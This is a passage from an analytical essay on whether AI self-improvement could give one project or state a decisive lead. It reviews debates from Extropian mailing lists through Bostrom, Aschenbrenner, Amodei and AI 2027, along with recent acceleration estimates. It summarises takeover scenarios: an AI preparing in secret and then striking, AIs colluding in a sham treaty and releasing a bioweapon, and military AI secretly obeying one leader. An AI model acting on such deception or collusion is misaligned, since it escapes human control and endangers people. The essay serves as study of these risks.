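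Nielsen has since become more worried. In essays from 2023 onwards, he has written about "recipes for ruin", simple and cheap methods of mass destruction that a superintelligence might discover. Such recipes would enable many people to cause mass destruction, which is a different danger from one owner of a superintelligence ruling everyone else.

A second doubt was whether an assembler would let its owner overpower everyone else. In September 1999 den Otter wrote on the list that superintelligence meant, almost by definition, an extremely uneven distribution of power. Bradbury (1999) disagreed in *Re: Transhuman Beach Party*. If Zyvex, a company that was trying to build assemblers, handed one over tomorrow, he expected "little power shift and little rapid change", because nobody had designs for it to build or an AI to run on its computers. Once people knew that assembly worked, he thought,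 every country would put huge teams of engineers to work on reproducing it, and some would probably leave the patent treaties to do so. A researcher who saw how to build an assembler would ask an investment banker for $100 million. A single owner could keep control only with finished designs for machines that would eliminate everyone else before they could defend themselves, and Bradbury was "very doubtful" that this could happen.

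Bradbury was much more concerned that somebody might create a self-improving, amoral AI early on and that it might get hold of nanotechnology. This fits the rest of his post, because such an AI could supply the designs that his assembler owner lacks. He was therefore closer than he sounds to Bostrom, whose uploads have 2,700 years to draw up designs.

### Decisive strategic advantage

In his 2014 book, Bostrom revised the argument so that it no longer began with nanotechnology, and asked how a project might get a decisive strategic advantage.

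First, it needs a large enough lead over its rivals. In the nuclear and space races, the second country usually followed within months or a few years, so a takeoff lasting days or weeks would almost certainly end before the second project began its own. A slower takeoff might also leave a large enough gap. Suppose going from human-level AI to a strong superintelligence takes a year, people still do most of the work of improving the AI for the first nine months, and the leader is six months ahead. The leader would then have its superintelligence three months before the follower's AI starts doing most of the work of improving itself.

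Next, the project must turn intelligence into power. Bostrom listed six "superpowers": improving intelligence, strategy, manipulating people, hacking, technological research, and making money. According to *Superintelligence 8*, a post from an online reading group on the book, a system has a superpower only if it exceeds the combined abilities of the rest of civilisation in that area. Bostrom thought that a machine with the first superpower could give itself the other five. This is his answer to Nielsen's doubt about capacity, since a Feynman who could redesign his own mind could also give himself a politician's skills.

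Bostrom's book still uses nanotechnology as an illustration. In its takeover scenario, an AI prepares in secret and then strikes, perhaps with nerve gas or mosquito-sized robots made by microscopic factories spread across the globe. Much of the scenario's speed still comes from Drexler's technology. The AI might instead hijack politics, manipulate markets or hack into existing weapons, but Bostrom thought these routes might be needlessly slow.

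Finally, the holder must be willing to use the advantage. The United States did not use its nuclear monopoly to conquer the world. Bostrom suggested several things that restrain human groups, including the lives that would be lost, aversion to risk, and conspirators' fear of each other. If sixty people out of a hundred can seize power and shut out the rest, thirty-five of the sixty can then shut out the other twenty-five. A single AI would not have this problem, and a big enough technological lead would let it conquer others with little loss.

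Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who later worked at OpenAI, doubted that AI would make one team productive enough to overpower everyone else. In the comments on KatjaGrace (2014), *Superintelligence 7*, another post from the reading group, he gave the example of a team with a budget of a billion dollars. If AI made the team a thousand times as productive, it would do a trillion dollars' worth of work a year and still be smaller than the world's militaries. A 10,000-fold gain would give it only a modest fraction of world output. Christiano also thought governments were more likely to confiscate such a firm's assets than the firm was to rob the world. He accepted that a very fast and unexpected jump in ability could change this.

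The starting budget in that calculation is out of date. A laboratory that spends $30 billion a year would need only a hundredfold gain to match world military spending of roughly $3 trillion a year. But the laboratory would produce research and software, and it would need time to turn these into anything that could stop a government from seizing its buildings.

### Aschenbrenner, Amodei and *AI 2027*

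In *Situational Awareness*, Aschenbrenner gave the argument dates and made a state the winner. He extended existing trends to conclude that AI could do an AI researcher's job by about 2027. Perhaps 100 million automated researchers would then fit a decade of AI progress into a year or less. The resulting superintelligences would speed up other sciences and robotics in the same way, and therefore the development of weapons. He argued that a lead of that size decides wars, citing the Gulf War of 1991, in which an American-led coalition with a technological lead of a few decades at most destroyed the Iraqi army with few losses of its own. He thought that a superintelligence might even defeat a nuclear deterrent by finding submarines, intercepting missiles and sending tiny drones to sabotage launchers. He believed China could compete, so he argued that the democracies had to win. A course page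 at Aalborg University describes this as one of the most hawkish mainstream perspectives on AI governance.

The Gulf War is a weaker example than it seems. The political scientist Stephen Biddle argued in 1996 that the coalition's technology worked so well because Iraqi troops made serious mistakes, such as preparing their positions badly, and that more skilful opponents would have suffered much less. The coalition also stopped short of Baghdad. When American forces invaded in 2003, they took the city in three weeks and then fought an insurgency for years. Drexler had made a similar point about nuclear weapons, that winning a war does not mean being able to rule the losers.

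In the essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, Amodei pictured powerful AI as a "country of geniuses in a datacenter", with millions of copies working at perhaps 10 to 100 times human speed. He expected slow experiments, missing data and human institutions to limit AI to 50 to 100 years of progress in biology within five to ten years. He argued that because democracies control much of the chip supply chain, together they could build AI faster than their adversaries and delay them by withholding equipment. The democracies would turn this lead into military superiority and offer a share of AI's benefits to countries that supported them. As more countries joined, the remaining adversaries would find it better to take the same deal than to compete. The initial lead could be temporary, provided that the coalition used it to secure a lasting one.

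Amodei wrote at length about what limits intelligence in medicine but very little about its limits in war. New weapons also need tests, factories and trained crews, so they would probably face similar delays. Such delays weaken his conclusion less than Aschenbrenner's, because a coalition with allies and something to offer does not have to disarm everybody by force.

*AI 2027* presents many of its premises as events in a month-by-month story. An American company automates programming and then AI research. China steals one of its models but remains months behind. By the end of 2027 the company has a superintelligence, and officials worry that a lead of a few months could leave the other side defenceless against cyberattack or undo nuclear deterrence. In one ending, each government gives factories, robots and weapons to its AI because the other is doing so. The two AIs arrange a sham treaty,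 and in 2030 they kill nearly everyone with a biological weapon. In the other ending, the company slows down to make its AI trustworthy. A small committee of American officials and executives ends up with enormous power, and the Chinese government falls.

In this story people hand over much of the power themselves. Kokotajlo had suggested something similar years earlier in KatjaGrace's comment thread. One reader had cited Cortés and Pizarro as examples of a few hundred men with better technology conquering an empire. Others objected that the conquests were largely due to epidemics and large numbers of local allies. Kokotajlo replied that an AI would have allies too, and that its takeover might look like a world war between human factions, with the AI advising one of them. On this account a takeover could happen without nanotechnology, but only if governments trusted a system they barely understood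 and kept trusting it while it acquired an army.

### What replaced nanotechnology

| Step | 1986–1998 | 2024–2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Thinking | One mind runs a million times faster than a person | Millions of copies run perhaps 10 to 100 times faster |
| Testing | Molecular laboratories finish experiments in minutes | Software tests are fast, but physical tests can take months or years |
| Production | Assemblers copy themselves within the hour | People and machines build factories, which build robots |
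| Weapons | Self-copying machines | Cyberattacks, drones, missile defence, engineered germs |
| Human help | Almost none after the first assembler | Chip makers, officials and soldiers, until robots replace them |
| Lead that decides | Perhaps a day | Months to a year or two |

In today's arguments, automated research has the role that sped-up uploads had in earlier ones. It supplies the designs that Bradbury's assembler owner lacked, and how large a lead can grow depends on how much each advance speeds up further research.

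Nothing in the modern versions of the argument multiplies as fast as Drexler's assembler. Going from 10,000 robots to a billion takes about 17 doublings. At the assembler's rate of one doubling every thousand seconds, that would take less than five hours. If robot factories doubled the number of robots every year, it would take 17 years, and at four doublings a year, more than four years. Robots could still transform the balance of power in that time, but other governments would notice the buildup as it happened.

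Cyberattacks come closer to the old speed because they need no factories, but their victims repair the damage. The Stuxnet worm, widely attributed to the United States and Israel, wrecked about a thousand Iranian centrifuges around 2010, and Iran soon replaced them. In *The Myth of Cyberwar* (2013), the political scientist Erik Gartzke argued that such attacks rarely change the balance of power unless physical force follows. A far better hacker might cut off a whole country's electricity and communications at once, but an army would still have to arrive before engineers restored them.

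Engineered germs copy themselves, as assemblers would. An AI that wants to get rid of people could use them, as the AIs in *AI 2027* do, but they are much less useful to a government that wants living subjects and has its own population to protect. The substitutes for nanotechnology therefore give more support to the fear that a hostile AI could exterminate people than to the fear that a company or a state could rule the world.

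### Critics of the step from lead to control

A country that is losing in every other respect can still destroy the winner's cities if it has nuclear weapons. To escape retaliation, an attacker would have to destroy the other side's weapons in a first strike, paralyse its command system, or shoot down what it launched. In *The End of Mutual Assured Destruction?* (*Foreign Affairs*, 2025), Sam Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani concluded that each would remain very difficult even with advanced AI.

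Simple arithmetic supports them. Suppose an attacker has a 99 percent chance of destroying each of 300 launchers, and the chances are independent. It then has only about a 5 percent chance of destroying them all, and on average three survive. A superintelligence might find a method nobody has thought of, but its government could not rehearse the whole attack and would have to risk its own cities on the machine's prediction that the attack would work.

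Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, revived something like Nielsen's distinction in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They argue that intelligence matters here only if it brings power, meaning the ability to change one's environment. Modern people have much the same brains as their distant ancestors but are far more powerful because of technology, and Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to add to what people can do. They also argue that society can limit what it allows AI systems to control. This is a strong argument against the idea that a machine could win by cleverness alone, but it is weaker against the scenario in *AI 2027*, where governments remove the limits themselves because they fear each other.

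Within a single country, a smaller lead might be enough to seize power. Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argued in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) that rulers have always depended on soldiers and officials who could refuse to obey, and that AI could replace both. If the military's AI systems secretly followed the orders of a president or company head, that person could take over the state without outproducing the rest of the world or finding foreign submarines, though other nuclear powers would still have their weapons.

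## Can AI improve itself fast enough to turn a small lead into a large one?

Once AI does the research that produces better AI, the value of a lead depends on how much each advance speeds up the next. A laboratory six months ahead might end up far beyond its rivals, or its six-month lead might matter less every year. Yudkowsky, Hanson and More disagreed about this in September 1998. Their disagreement comes down to the size of that speedup, but none of them gave a figure for it.

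### Yudkowsky, Hanson and More in 1998

Yudkowsky expected someone to write a "seed AI", a program able to improve its own code. It could start out far less capable than a person, as long as each improvement helped it find another. New chips need factories, but a program can rewrite itself as fast as it can run, and he wrote that the whole process could take "a fraction of a second". In a post of 18 September, he thought that with a computer as powerful as a brain and a project on the scale of the Manhattan Project, he could build an AI with superhuman scientific abilities within five years, and that the singularity would follow between an hour and a year later.

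He offered no calculation for these figures. A week earlier, Yudkowsky had argued that the debate about Vinge was either about how a specific AI would develop, "which is an argument about real things", or a battle of analogies that nobody could settle. Hanson replied about an hour later that Yudkowsky's assumptions were too unusual to represent Vinge's, and that his analysis was too opaque. Nobody in 1998 had a seed AI to examine. The closest had been EURISKO, a program from around 1980 that revised its own rules of thumb. Yudkowsky said he would have given a 5 percent chance of a singularity when its author, Douglas Lenat, ran it. EURISKO won a tournament of a space-combat game, but its discoveries then petered out.

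The passage that Yudkowsky later called only an illustration is clearer than his forecasts. In it, human engineers double the speed of computers every two years. If computers as able as people take over the engineering, the first doubling takes two years. The next takes one year, because the computers now think twice as fast, and the one after that takes six months. The doubling times keep halving, so they add up to four years, at which point the speed is infinite.

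Hanson objected that this argument assumes the task stays equally hard. People make the easiest improvements first, so the remaining ones are harder. Schools teach the most valuable ideas early, and a factory worker's productivity rises more slowly with each year of practice. For decades, computer tools had made chip engineers much "smarter" without accelerating Moore's law, the steady doubling of the number of transistors on a chip, because the design tasks had become harder too. Hanson also argued that a quicker thinker could raise output once, by lowering the cost of some kinds of work, without making output grow any faster after that.

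Max More doubted that superintelligence would soon follow human-level AI. Cognitive scientists already have human-level intelligence and haven't used it to make anyone smarter, so he saw no reason to expect an AI of the same level to do better. He thought speed alone would not help much, because researchers can already divide the thinking among themselves, and a fast mind must still wait for experiments. He guessed that enormous gains in intelligence might take years, decades or even centuries.

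More's comparison overlooks that AI researchers edit their models, run them again and keep the better versions every day, which cognitive scientists cannot do with brains. But he also expected that if millions of fast minds worked together, they would make "impressively swift improvements" without any sudden break, which is roughly what some laboratories now report.

### A six-month lead under three values of r

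Let *I* be the ability of a project's AI, and suppose that the AI does all the research on its successors. A simple growth law is

dI/dt = k · I^r

Here dI/dt is the speed of improvement, k is a constant that sets the overall pace, and r is the strength of the feedback. If r is 1, doubling the AI's ability doubles the speed of improvement, so ability grows at a constant percentage rate. If r is 2, doubling the ability makes improvement four times as fast, so the percentage growth rate rises. If r is ½, improvement becomes only 1.4 times as fast, so the percentage growth rate falls. In Yudkowsky's illustration, each doubling takes half as long as the one before, which corresponds to an r of exactly 2. If tasks get harder as the AI improves, as Hanson describes, r is lower.

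Now let a rival follow the same path six months behind.

- **r = 1.** Ability grows exponentially. With a doubling time of three months, six months are worth two doublings, and the leader stays exactly 4 times ahead.
- **r = 2.** The solution is I = 1/(k(T − t)), where T is the date at which the formula reaches infinity. The leader's ability divided by the rival's is (T − t + 6)/(T − t). If T is 24 months away, this is 30/24, or 1.25, at the start. At month 18 it is 12/6, or 2, and at month 23 it is 7/1.
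- **r = ½.** Ability grows as the square of the time since the leader began, and the ratio is (t/(t − 6))². If the leader began a year ago, it is 4 times ahead today, but the ratio shrinks towards 1.

| Months from now | r = ½ | r = 1 | r = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 | 4 | 1.25 |
| 12 | 1.8 | 4 | 1.5 |
| 18 | 1.6 | 4 | 2 |
| 23 | 1.5 | 4 | 7 |

The rival is six months behind in every column, but the gap in ability that this delay produces grows or shrinks depending on r. The model leaves out copying and anything that might make the rival fall further behind, so it cannot show whether the gains stay inside one project.

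No real AI becomes infinitely capable. A shortage of computers, or the limits of what software can do, would slow its progress before T. The leader would slow down first, and the rival would then begin to close the gap. So even with an r of 2, the leader's advantage might be very large for only a few months.

The value of r also depends on how one measures ability. On a logarithmic scale, the constant ratio in the middle column becomes a constant difference, and an r of 1 becomes an r of 0. Researchers commonly use effective compute, the amount of computing that older training methods would need to produce an equally good model. The research group Epoch AI has estimated that the computing used to train leading models grew by a factor of four to five each year up to 2024, and that better methods multiplied effective compute by roughly another three each year. Together, these imply a doubling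 time of a little over three months, so the middle column is close to recent history. A fourfold lead in effective compute is very valuable commercially, but a rival can cancel it by using four times as much computing.

### Estimates of r

In 1998 Hanson asked the list whether anyone had figures on how many people were researching computer hardware. In *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), Nicholas Bloom and three other economists found that doubling chip density took more than 18 times as many researchers as it had in the early 1970s, so Hanson was right that the design tasks had become harder.

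This doesn't show that r is below 1. Over roughly the same four decades, the number of transistors on a chip doubled about 21 times, while research effort doubled only about four times. If the chips had been doing the research, the effort would also have doubled 21 times, far more than was needed to keep up as the research got harder. Diminishing returns slow an intelligence explosion, but they stop it only if they are steep enough. We can't tell from the chip figures how steep they are for AI, because chip research depends on expensive factories as well as thought.

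Economists who study AI define r slightly differently, as the number of times software efficiency doubles each time total research effort doubles. Their r differs in value from the exponent in the equation, but both cross 1 at the same point. Ege Erdil, Tamay Besiroglu and Anson Ho estimated in 2024 that r was about 1.4 for computer vision and about 0.8 for a chess program, with wide margins of error. In 2025 Davidson and Tom Houlden put it between 0.4 and 3.6 for AI software in general, with a middle value of 1.2. That range is a judgement based on thin data, and it is consistent with both Hanson's view and Yudkowsky's.

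Small differences in r around 1 matter a great deal. On simple assumptions, an r of 1.2 in the economists' sense corresponds to an exponent of about 1.17 in the equation. If ability now doubles every three months, T is about 26 months away with that exponent. With an r of 0.8, growth slows and T never comes.

These figures also come from periods when researchers had more computers every year. If AI makes research labour abundant while the number of chips stays the same, experiments will become scarce, as More expected. Suppose that labour and computing matter equally, so that research output is proportional to the square root of their product. With computing fixed, doubling the labour raises output by only about 40%, and r falls by half. Computer vision's r would drop from 1.4 to 0.7, which is too low to sustain an explosion.

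It is unclear whether labour can replace computing in AI research. Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu studied the question in 2025, using about a decade of data on four leading laboratories. In one version of their analysis, labour easily replaced computing, which would permit an intelligence explosion on existing chips. In another, which allowed for the growing size of the experiments needed at the frontier, labour hardly replaced computing at all, which would rule out such an explosion.

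### AI's share of the work at Anthropic

Anthropic has published the most figures on how much AI contributes to AI research. In an October 2026 securities filing, it reported that its model Claude wrote over 90 percent of the company's code contributions in September, and that each engineer contributed more than 45 times as much code per day as in 2024. These figures measure the volume of code rather than research progress, and somebody still has to decide what to write and check that it works. AI Forecast Ledger's *The Wire* (2026) cites a study, covered by Ars Technica, in which coding agents produced more code but no more finished software, because people could not review the code fast enough.

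A second figure relates more directly to research. Anthropic estimates that Claude led 26 percent of the company's research and development work in August 2026, under human supervision, up from less than 1 percent in February. But Anthropic's own models supplied the ratings, and an AI could lead a quarter of the work without speeding up the whole by much if that quarter wasn't the bottleneck.

The best evidence on speed comes from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models and that sent staff to work at Anthropic for eleven weeks. The staff held about fifteen interviews and studied internal data on test scores, computing and staff numbers, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR took no payment apart from free use of Anthropic's models. It measured progress mainly with an index that combines many test scores on one scale. Since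 October 2025, the scores of Anthropic's models on this index have risen 1.9 times as fast as in the preceding year and a half, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. METR guessed that AI accounts for perhaps 80 percent of the current acceleration.

Outsiders can check little of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) explains that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to avoid helping other developers. Anthropic's August report said publicly that AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026) reports that the central estimate in the private version was just below two, and that the company thought it plausible that the true figure was higher. METR's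 *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) calls it plausible that the July models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold, though it agrees that they posed little risk of catastrophe.

Doubling progress requires far more than doubling the research labour. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the assessment, explained why in three steps (Cotra 2026, in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*).

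1. Models improve through better methods and through more computing for training, and automated research speeds up only the methods. If each used to supply half the growth, methods must now improve three times as fast for the total to double. Cotra allows for two to three times.
2. Finding better methods takes both labour and experiments. If the two matter equally and the computing for experiments grows no faster than before, the labour must increase by the square of the speed-up, which is 4 to 9 times.
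3. Faster progress also uses up the easy ideas sooner. After several months of it, Anthropic may need about 10 times the labour just to maintain the new pace.

Anthropic's staff informally estimate their own speed-up at about 12 times, surprisingly close to Cotra's figure. But staff are poor judges of their own productivity, and her figure depends heavily on the assumption in her second step.

Hanson could fairly cite these numbers as support, since code per engineer has risen more than 45-fold since 2024 and research labour perhaps tenfold, while progress has sped up about twofold. Yudkowsky could answer that the labour now comes from AI, and that a better AI will supply more of it. Neither argument establishes the value of r, because the equation assumes that AI already does all the research, while at Anthropic it is still taking the work over from people. That handover raises k, which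 speeds up progress even if r is 1 or less, but the acceleration stops when no work is left to hand over. If r is above 1, progress would keep accelerating afterwards. One would expect to see a single doubling of the pace in either case.

A lead can become more valuable even if r is not above 1. If r is 1 and the doubling time falls from three months to six weeks for everyone, a six-month lead grows from a 4-fold advantage to a 16-fold one. A leader that speeds up before its rivals do gains even more.

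### Choosing experiments

If computing power limits research, an AI that chose its experiments well could loosen the limit by learning more from the same number of chips. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) measures how well models do this on eight research problems, such as selecting training data and making a model resist hostile prompts. The model under test proposes an experiment, a separate AI programmer writes the code and runs it, and the model reads the results and proposes the next experiment. Each attempt gets 40 hours on one Nvidia H100 chip. The programmer is always the same, so differences in the results reflect the models' judgement rather than their coding skill.

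Jaffe and Sherburn also recruited 24 human experts, at least two for each problem, who worked under the same conditions and without AI advice. The best human attempt at each problem became the standard. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 matched that standard with less than half the computing, a multiplier of 2.3, and at about a thirtieth of the cost. The confidence interval runs from 1.15 to 4.37, so the model might be only slightly better than the experts. Since December 2025 the multiplier of the leading models has doubled about every three months, compared with every 14 months before that.

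The quality of the final results, however, improved at a steady rate. Measured against the experts' results, the models' scores doubled every 14.6 months from 2023 to 2026. Recent models reach a good answer much sooner, but the best answer they reach in 40 hours has kept improving at the old rate. Getting there sooner helps a laboratory that is short of chips. If progress depends on finding things that the experts would never have found, the slower trend is probably more relevant.

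The problems are also easy to check and give quick feedback. Somebody else has chosen them, so *TasteVal* doesn't test the ability to decide what is worth studying. *IdeaTaste* (2026) tests this by comparing more than 90,000 research proposals from AI systems with what human researchers in the same fields published in 2026. The systems fell well short of the human communities, mainly in turning a promising direction into a concrete approach. But this standard rewards agreement with people, so a system with better ideas than the field would score badly. Anthropic has a smaller test with a similar drawback, in which models choose between pairs of proposals for safety research. Human researchers agree with its reference answers only about 77 percent of the time.

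r also depends on how much harder research becomes as AI improves. None of these tests measures that, so forecasters have to assume a value. Jaffe and Sherburn put their trend into the forecasting model used by the AI Futures Project, Kokotajlo's group. The model's estimate of the chance that better research judgement alone would make each advance come faster than the last, with no additional computing, rose from 51 to 88 percent. This is roughly the chance that r is above 1. The result holds only if the three-month doubling continues and carries over from a single chip to a frontier laboratory.

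### The dates, then and now

The AI Futures Project revised its forecast on 10 November 2026. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculated from METR's figures that AI now makes progress 1.7 times as fast as it would otherwise be. Less than three months earlier, the chance of this was under 4 percent in even the most aggressive version of their model. All of them now expect that by the end of 2027, barring a deliberate slowdown, a company will be able to do better with AI researchers alone than with the world's best human researchers and no AI. Kokotajlo, who expected this soonest, had previously given even odds that it would happen before 2029. They also give a 35 to 65 percent chance that AI will surpass top experts at virtually every task before 2028.

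They reached these dates in several ways. Extending the recent trend in research judgement in a straight line gives the summer of 2027, extending Anthropic's figures on automation gives late 2027, and extending the speed-ups that staff report gives the middle of 2028. Among the runs of their full model that matched METR's figure, the median was February 2027. The agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because several of the methods start from the same estimate at the same company. The straight-line methods also don't provide an estimate of r, since they leave out any further speed-up from automation. Another calculation, based on a simple model of Davidson's, puts superintelligence about a year away but assumes a self-sustaining explosion.

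In some runs, which bear more directly on r, they also assumed that the speed-up from AI was 1.2 times in May 2026. Adding this figure made the forecasts later because, although a rise from 1.2 to 1.7 in six months is fast, most runs that reached 1.7 by November were rising even faster.

The dates from the 1990s are very different from these. Yudkowsky had "Singularity 2005" printed on T-shirts, though he called it a target, not a prediction. More than two decades after that date, it has not happened. His fraction of a second also looks wrong for AI as laboratories now build it. Training a new leading model takes weeks or months on very large numbers of chips, and no program has rewritten itself into something far better on the computer it started with. A future AI might find a way to do that, but the present acceleration is not evidence that one will.

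In 1993, Vinge wrote that he would be surprised if superhuman AI arrived before 2005 or after 2030. If the AI Futures Project is right, it will arrive near the end of that period, and his forecast will be one of the best long-range forecasts in the field. He would owe much of that success to reasoning from the growth of computer hardware, since the software behind recent AI progress did not yet exist.

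Hanson's date is the hardest to compare, because he was forecasting the growth of the world economy. In *Is a singularity just around the corner?* (1998), he estimated what share of its capital the world devotes to making more capital, adjusted for how much of the return investors keep. The share had risen from 13 percent in 1750 to 68 percent in 1995. At that rate it would approach 100 percent around 2150, when his model allows very fast growth. A single technology could bring the date forward only by improving almost every kind of capital, because whatever it left unimproved, from trained staff to regulatory approval, would hold back the rest. World output still grows by about 3 percent a year, which is consistent with his forecast. But an AI could pull far ahead of its rivals long before the growth figures showed it, and his paper gives no reason to think this would take 150 years.

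Recent forecasts have moved a long way too. In February, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* that measurable progress was running at about 65 percent of the pace in their scenario, which they later raised to about 75 percent. In the spring, AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Kokotajlo's date for fully automated programming from late 2029 to mid-2028. In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) changed little in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* and wrote that they felt somewhat more confident. By November they judged that AI's contribution to the pace of research was five months ahead of the scenario. All three of the year's revisions moved towards earlier dates, but one outside assessment can shift the forecast by a year or more, which makes it a weak basis for planning around any particular month.

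## Could one project advance faster than the rest of the world combined?

A growth model with one leader and one follower leaves out the world's other researchers, whose discoveries the leader normally also uses. To pull away from everyone, a project would have to improve faster by itself than all the others combined. In September 1998, members of the Extropians list disagreed about how small such a project could be.

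Den Otter, who wanted to get rich and set up a superintelligence laboratory, thought that transhumanists could build superintelligence first. He argued that they had a huge edge because their circle had an unusual amount of scientific talent and hardly anybody outside it understood what was coming. Yudkowsky replied on 8 September: "We ain't got no money. We ain't got no power." He wrote that the nanotechnology company Zyvex or the laboratories at MIT might have an edge, but that if all the Extropians worked together, they would only slow things down. The next day, den Otter admitted that the lack of money was "a major flaw" and proposed a "Singularity Club". Its members would watch one another closely and all upload themselves at the same time, so that none of them got ahead.

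Neither man argued that the job was too big for a small group. Yudkowsky even said that someone "really generous" might credit him with an edge because of his essay on how to program a superhuman AI.

Sandberg thought that advancing technology was too big a job for a small group. In his comment on Vinge, he accepted that one small group might end up totally dominant if technology accumulated faster than it spread. But he argued that people have to specialise as knowledge grows, and that an advanced project needs specialists from many fields. A small group that hired the experts it lacked would no longer be small. He guessed that the smallest group able to keep developing technology indefinitely lay "somewhere between the entire world economy and the population of a small nation".

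Sandberg offered no calculation to narrow this very wide range. His argument is also about getting far ahead in all areas at once. A group that led only in AI could be much smaller, and it might not need to hire specialists in other areas if its AI then did their work.

### UberTool and Douglas Engelbart

Ten years later, Hanson and Yudkowsky argued about this at length on *Overcoming Bias*. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) collects the posts, a later live debate, and some summaries.

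Hanson opened the main round on 12 November 2008 by asking readers to imagine they were venture capitalists considering a company called UberTool. The company has found a set of tools that are useful for improving one another. It plans to spend millions improving them, keep the results to itself, and use each improved set to make the next, until its costs are so low that it can enter and dominate most industries. Hanson asked what would convince an investor that this plan had even a tiny chance of working.

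Hanson then described the nearest real case, that of the American engineer Douglas Engelbart, who in 1962 proposed using computers to build tools that would help his team build better tools. In 1968 the team demonstrated the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing to a thousand computer professionals. Engelbart had foreseen what computers would be good for, and he had skilled people and several years. But his team did not become radically more productive, even at improving its own tools, and in the early 1970s he lost most of his funding. Hanson concluded that most tools need a few big insights and thousands of small ones, and that the small ones usually come from a large community of builders and users.

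Yudkowsky answered that Engelbart's feedback loop was too weak. Better software helped the team a little, but the same human brains still did the thinking, and the team still bought its chips and electricity from companies it could not improve. An AI that redesigned itself would be improving its own ability to design. This difference is real and limits what we can conclude from Engelbart's failure, but it doesn't show that an AI's loop would be strong enough to outpace the rest of the world.

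### What makes competitors' fortunes diverge

On 16 November Hanson listed fifteen factors that affect how far the best competitor finishes ahead of the others. Some of them widen the gap:

- competitors start with unequal resources, and each win makes the next one easier;
- somebody can grab a valuable resource cheaply and then defend it;
- quality depends on a few crucial design choices rather than many small ones;
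- laws stop competitors from sharing information or parts.

Other factors narrow the gap between competitors. Firms may need each other's products, so the winner's gains also benefit its suppliers. Information may leak, and shared standards make leaked information easier to use. Competitors may own shares in one another, or regulators may step in against a firm that wins too much. Yudkowsky agreed with every factor on the list and added some, most importantly how quickly a competitor can use its output in its own further work.

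Hanson thought the gap had narrowed over history. Our form of life seems to have wiped out every trace of any other on Earth, and early humans displaced their relatives almost completely. About half of farming's spread came from farmers taking territory, and half from their neighbours copying them and intermarrying. Industry spread more evenly still. He attributed the trend mainly to "info becoming much leakier", partly because people had more shared standards. If the trend held, the gains from the next great change would spread even more widely.

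Three or four events are very few to base a trend on, and Hanson later called them a useful but weak guide. He also conceded that northern Europe, unlike any single industrial city, did something closer to taking over the world. But the economic historian Angus Maddison's estimates support Hanson on output. Britain industrialised first, and its share of world production, excluding its colonies, rose from about 3 percent in 1700 to about 9 percent in 1870. It never came close to outproducing the rest of the world combined.

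Hanson had made a related argument during the Extropian years, in his 1999 essay "Dreams of Autarky". He wrote that futurists keep imagining things much more self-sufficient than anything in a modern economy, such as space colonies that make everything they use and factories that fit in a box. He counted the local singularity among these because it assumes that one small group can advance a field at will without relying on progress elsewhere.

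### Local and global takeoff

In a global takeoff, ability grows very fast, but improvements spread, so no project gets far ahead of the others. In a local takeoff, the project that makes the improvements keeps them. Hanson also expected rapid growth, and denied only that it would be local.

Suppose 20 AI projects each find one improvement a month, and each improvement makes any project that uses it 1 percent more capable. Then one project, the leader, has a breakthrough and starts finding two a month.

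| Who shares | Leader's improvements per month | Each rival's | Leader's ability after a year, relative to a rival's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everybody | 21 | 21 | Equal |
| Nobody | 2 | 1 | 1.13 times |
| Everybody but the leader, who still uses the others' work | 21 | 19 | 1.27 times |
| Everybody but the leader, who works in isolation | 2 | 19 | 0.13 times |

The isolated leader ends the year far behind, even though it is twice as productive as any rival. To keep up, it would have to find 19 improvements a month, as many as all its rivals combined. This was Hanson's objection to UberTool. A leader that takes improvements from others without sharing its own does much better, but after a year it is only 27 percent ahead.

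The example leaves out feedback. If a more capable project also finds improvements faster, the leader's two a month might become four and then eight, and the leader could soon match all the others combined. Hanson thought the leader's monthly number would stay small for a long time, while Yudkowsky thought it could reach 19 or more before anyone else noticed.

### "Total Nano Domination"

Yudkowsky replied to the point about self-sufficiency on 27 November in a post called "Total Nano Domination". He first conceded that self-copying machines would not appear overnight, because a machine can make 50, 90 or 99 percent of its own parts and still need one expensive chip from outside. He also conceded that when one country had complete self-copying machines, others would have nearly complete ones, and everybody would still have nuclear missiles. He was willing to believe that no state would ever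 get a sudden advantage this way.

He then asked what would happen if uploads arrived in a world that already had mature nanotechnology. If one country's uploads became sane enough to do research a day before anyone else's, and ran ten thousand times faster than people, an hour would give them about a year to repair and speed themselves up. In the next hour, running ten times faster still, they would get another ten years. Even a lead of fifty minutes might be enough. If a country found a way to make its uploads think 50 percent faster, it would gain an extra half-year of thought in those fifty minutes, and might use it to find another speedup or two.

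In the ordinary computer industry, a laboratory result that promises a 50 percent improvement has no immediate effect, because somebody has to build a factory first. Yudkowsky's general claim was that as a group takes over more of its own supply chain and research, such delays disappear and races become less stable. He did not believe the particular story, since he expected somebody to build a hostile AI first.

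The claim holds only if the group has already replaced its suppliers. Hanson noticed this and asked whether Yudkowsky was assuming very local production, in which a team builds everything on its own site with little loss of efficiency. Yudkowsky replied that a cubic metre of nanocomputers and a megawatt of electricity would be enough to run the uploads. That reduces how much the team needs to produce, but someone must still have made the nanocomputers.

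### A few deep insights or a great deal of content

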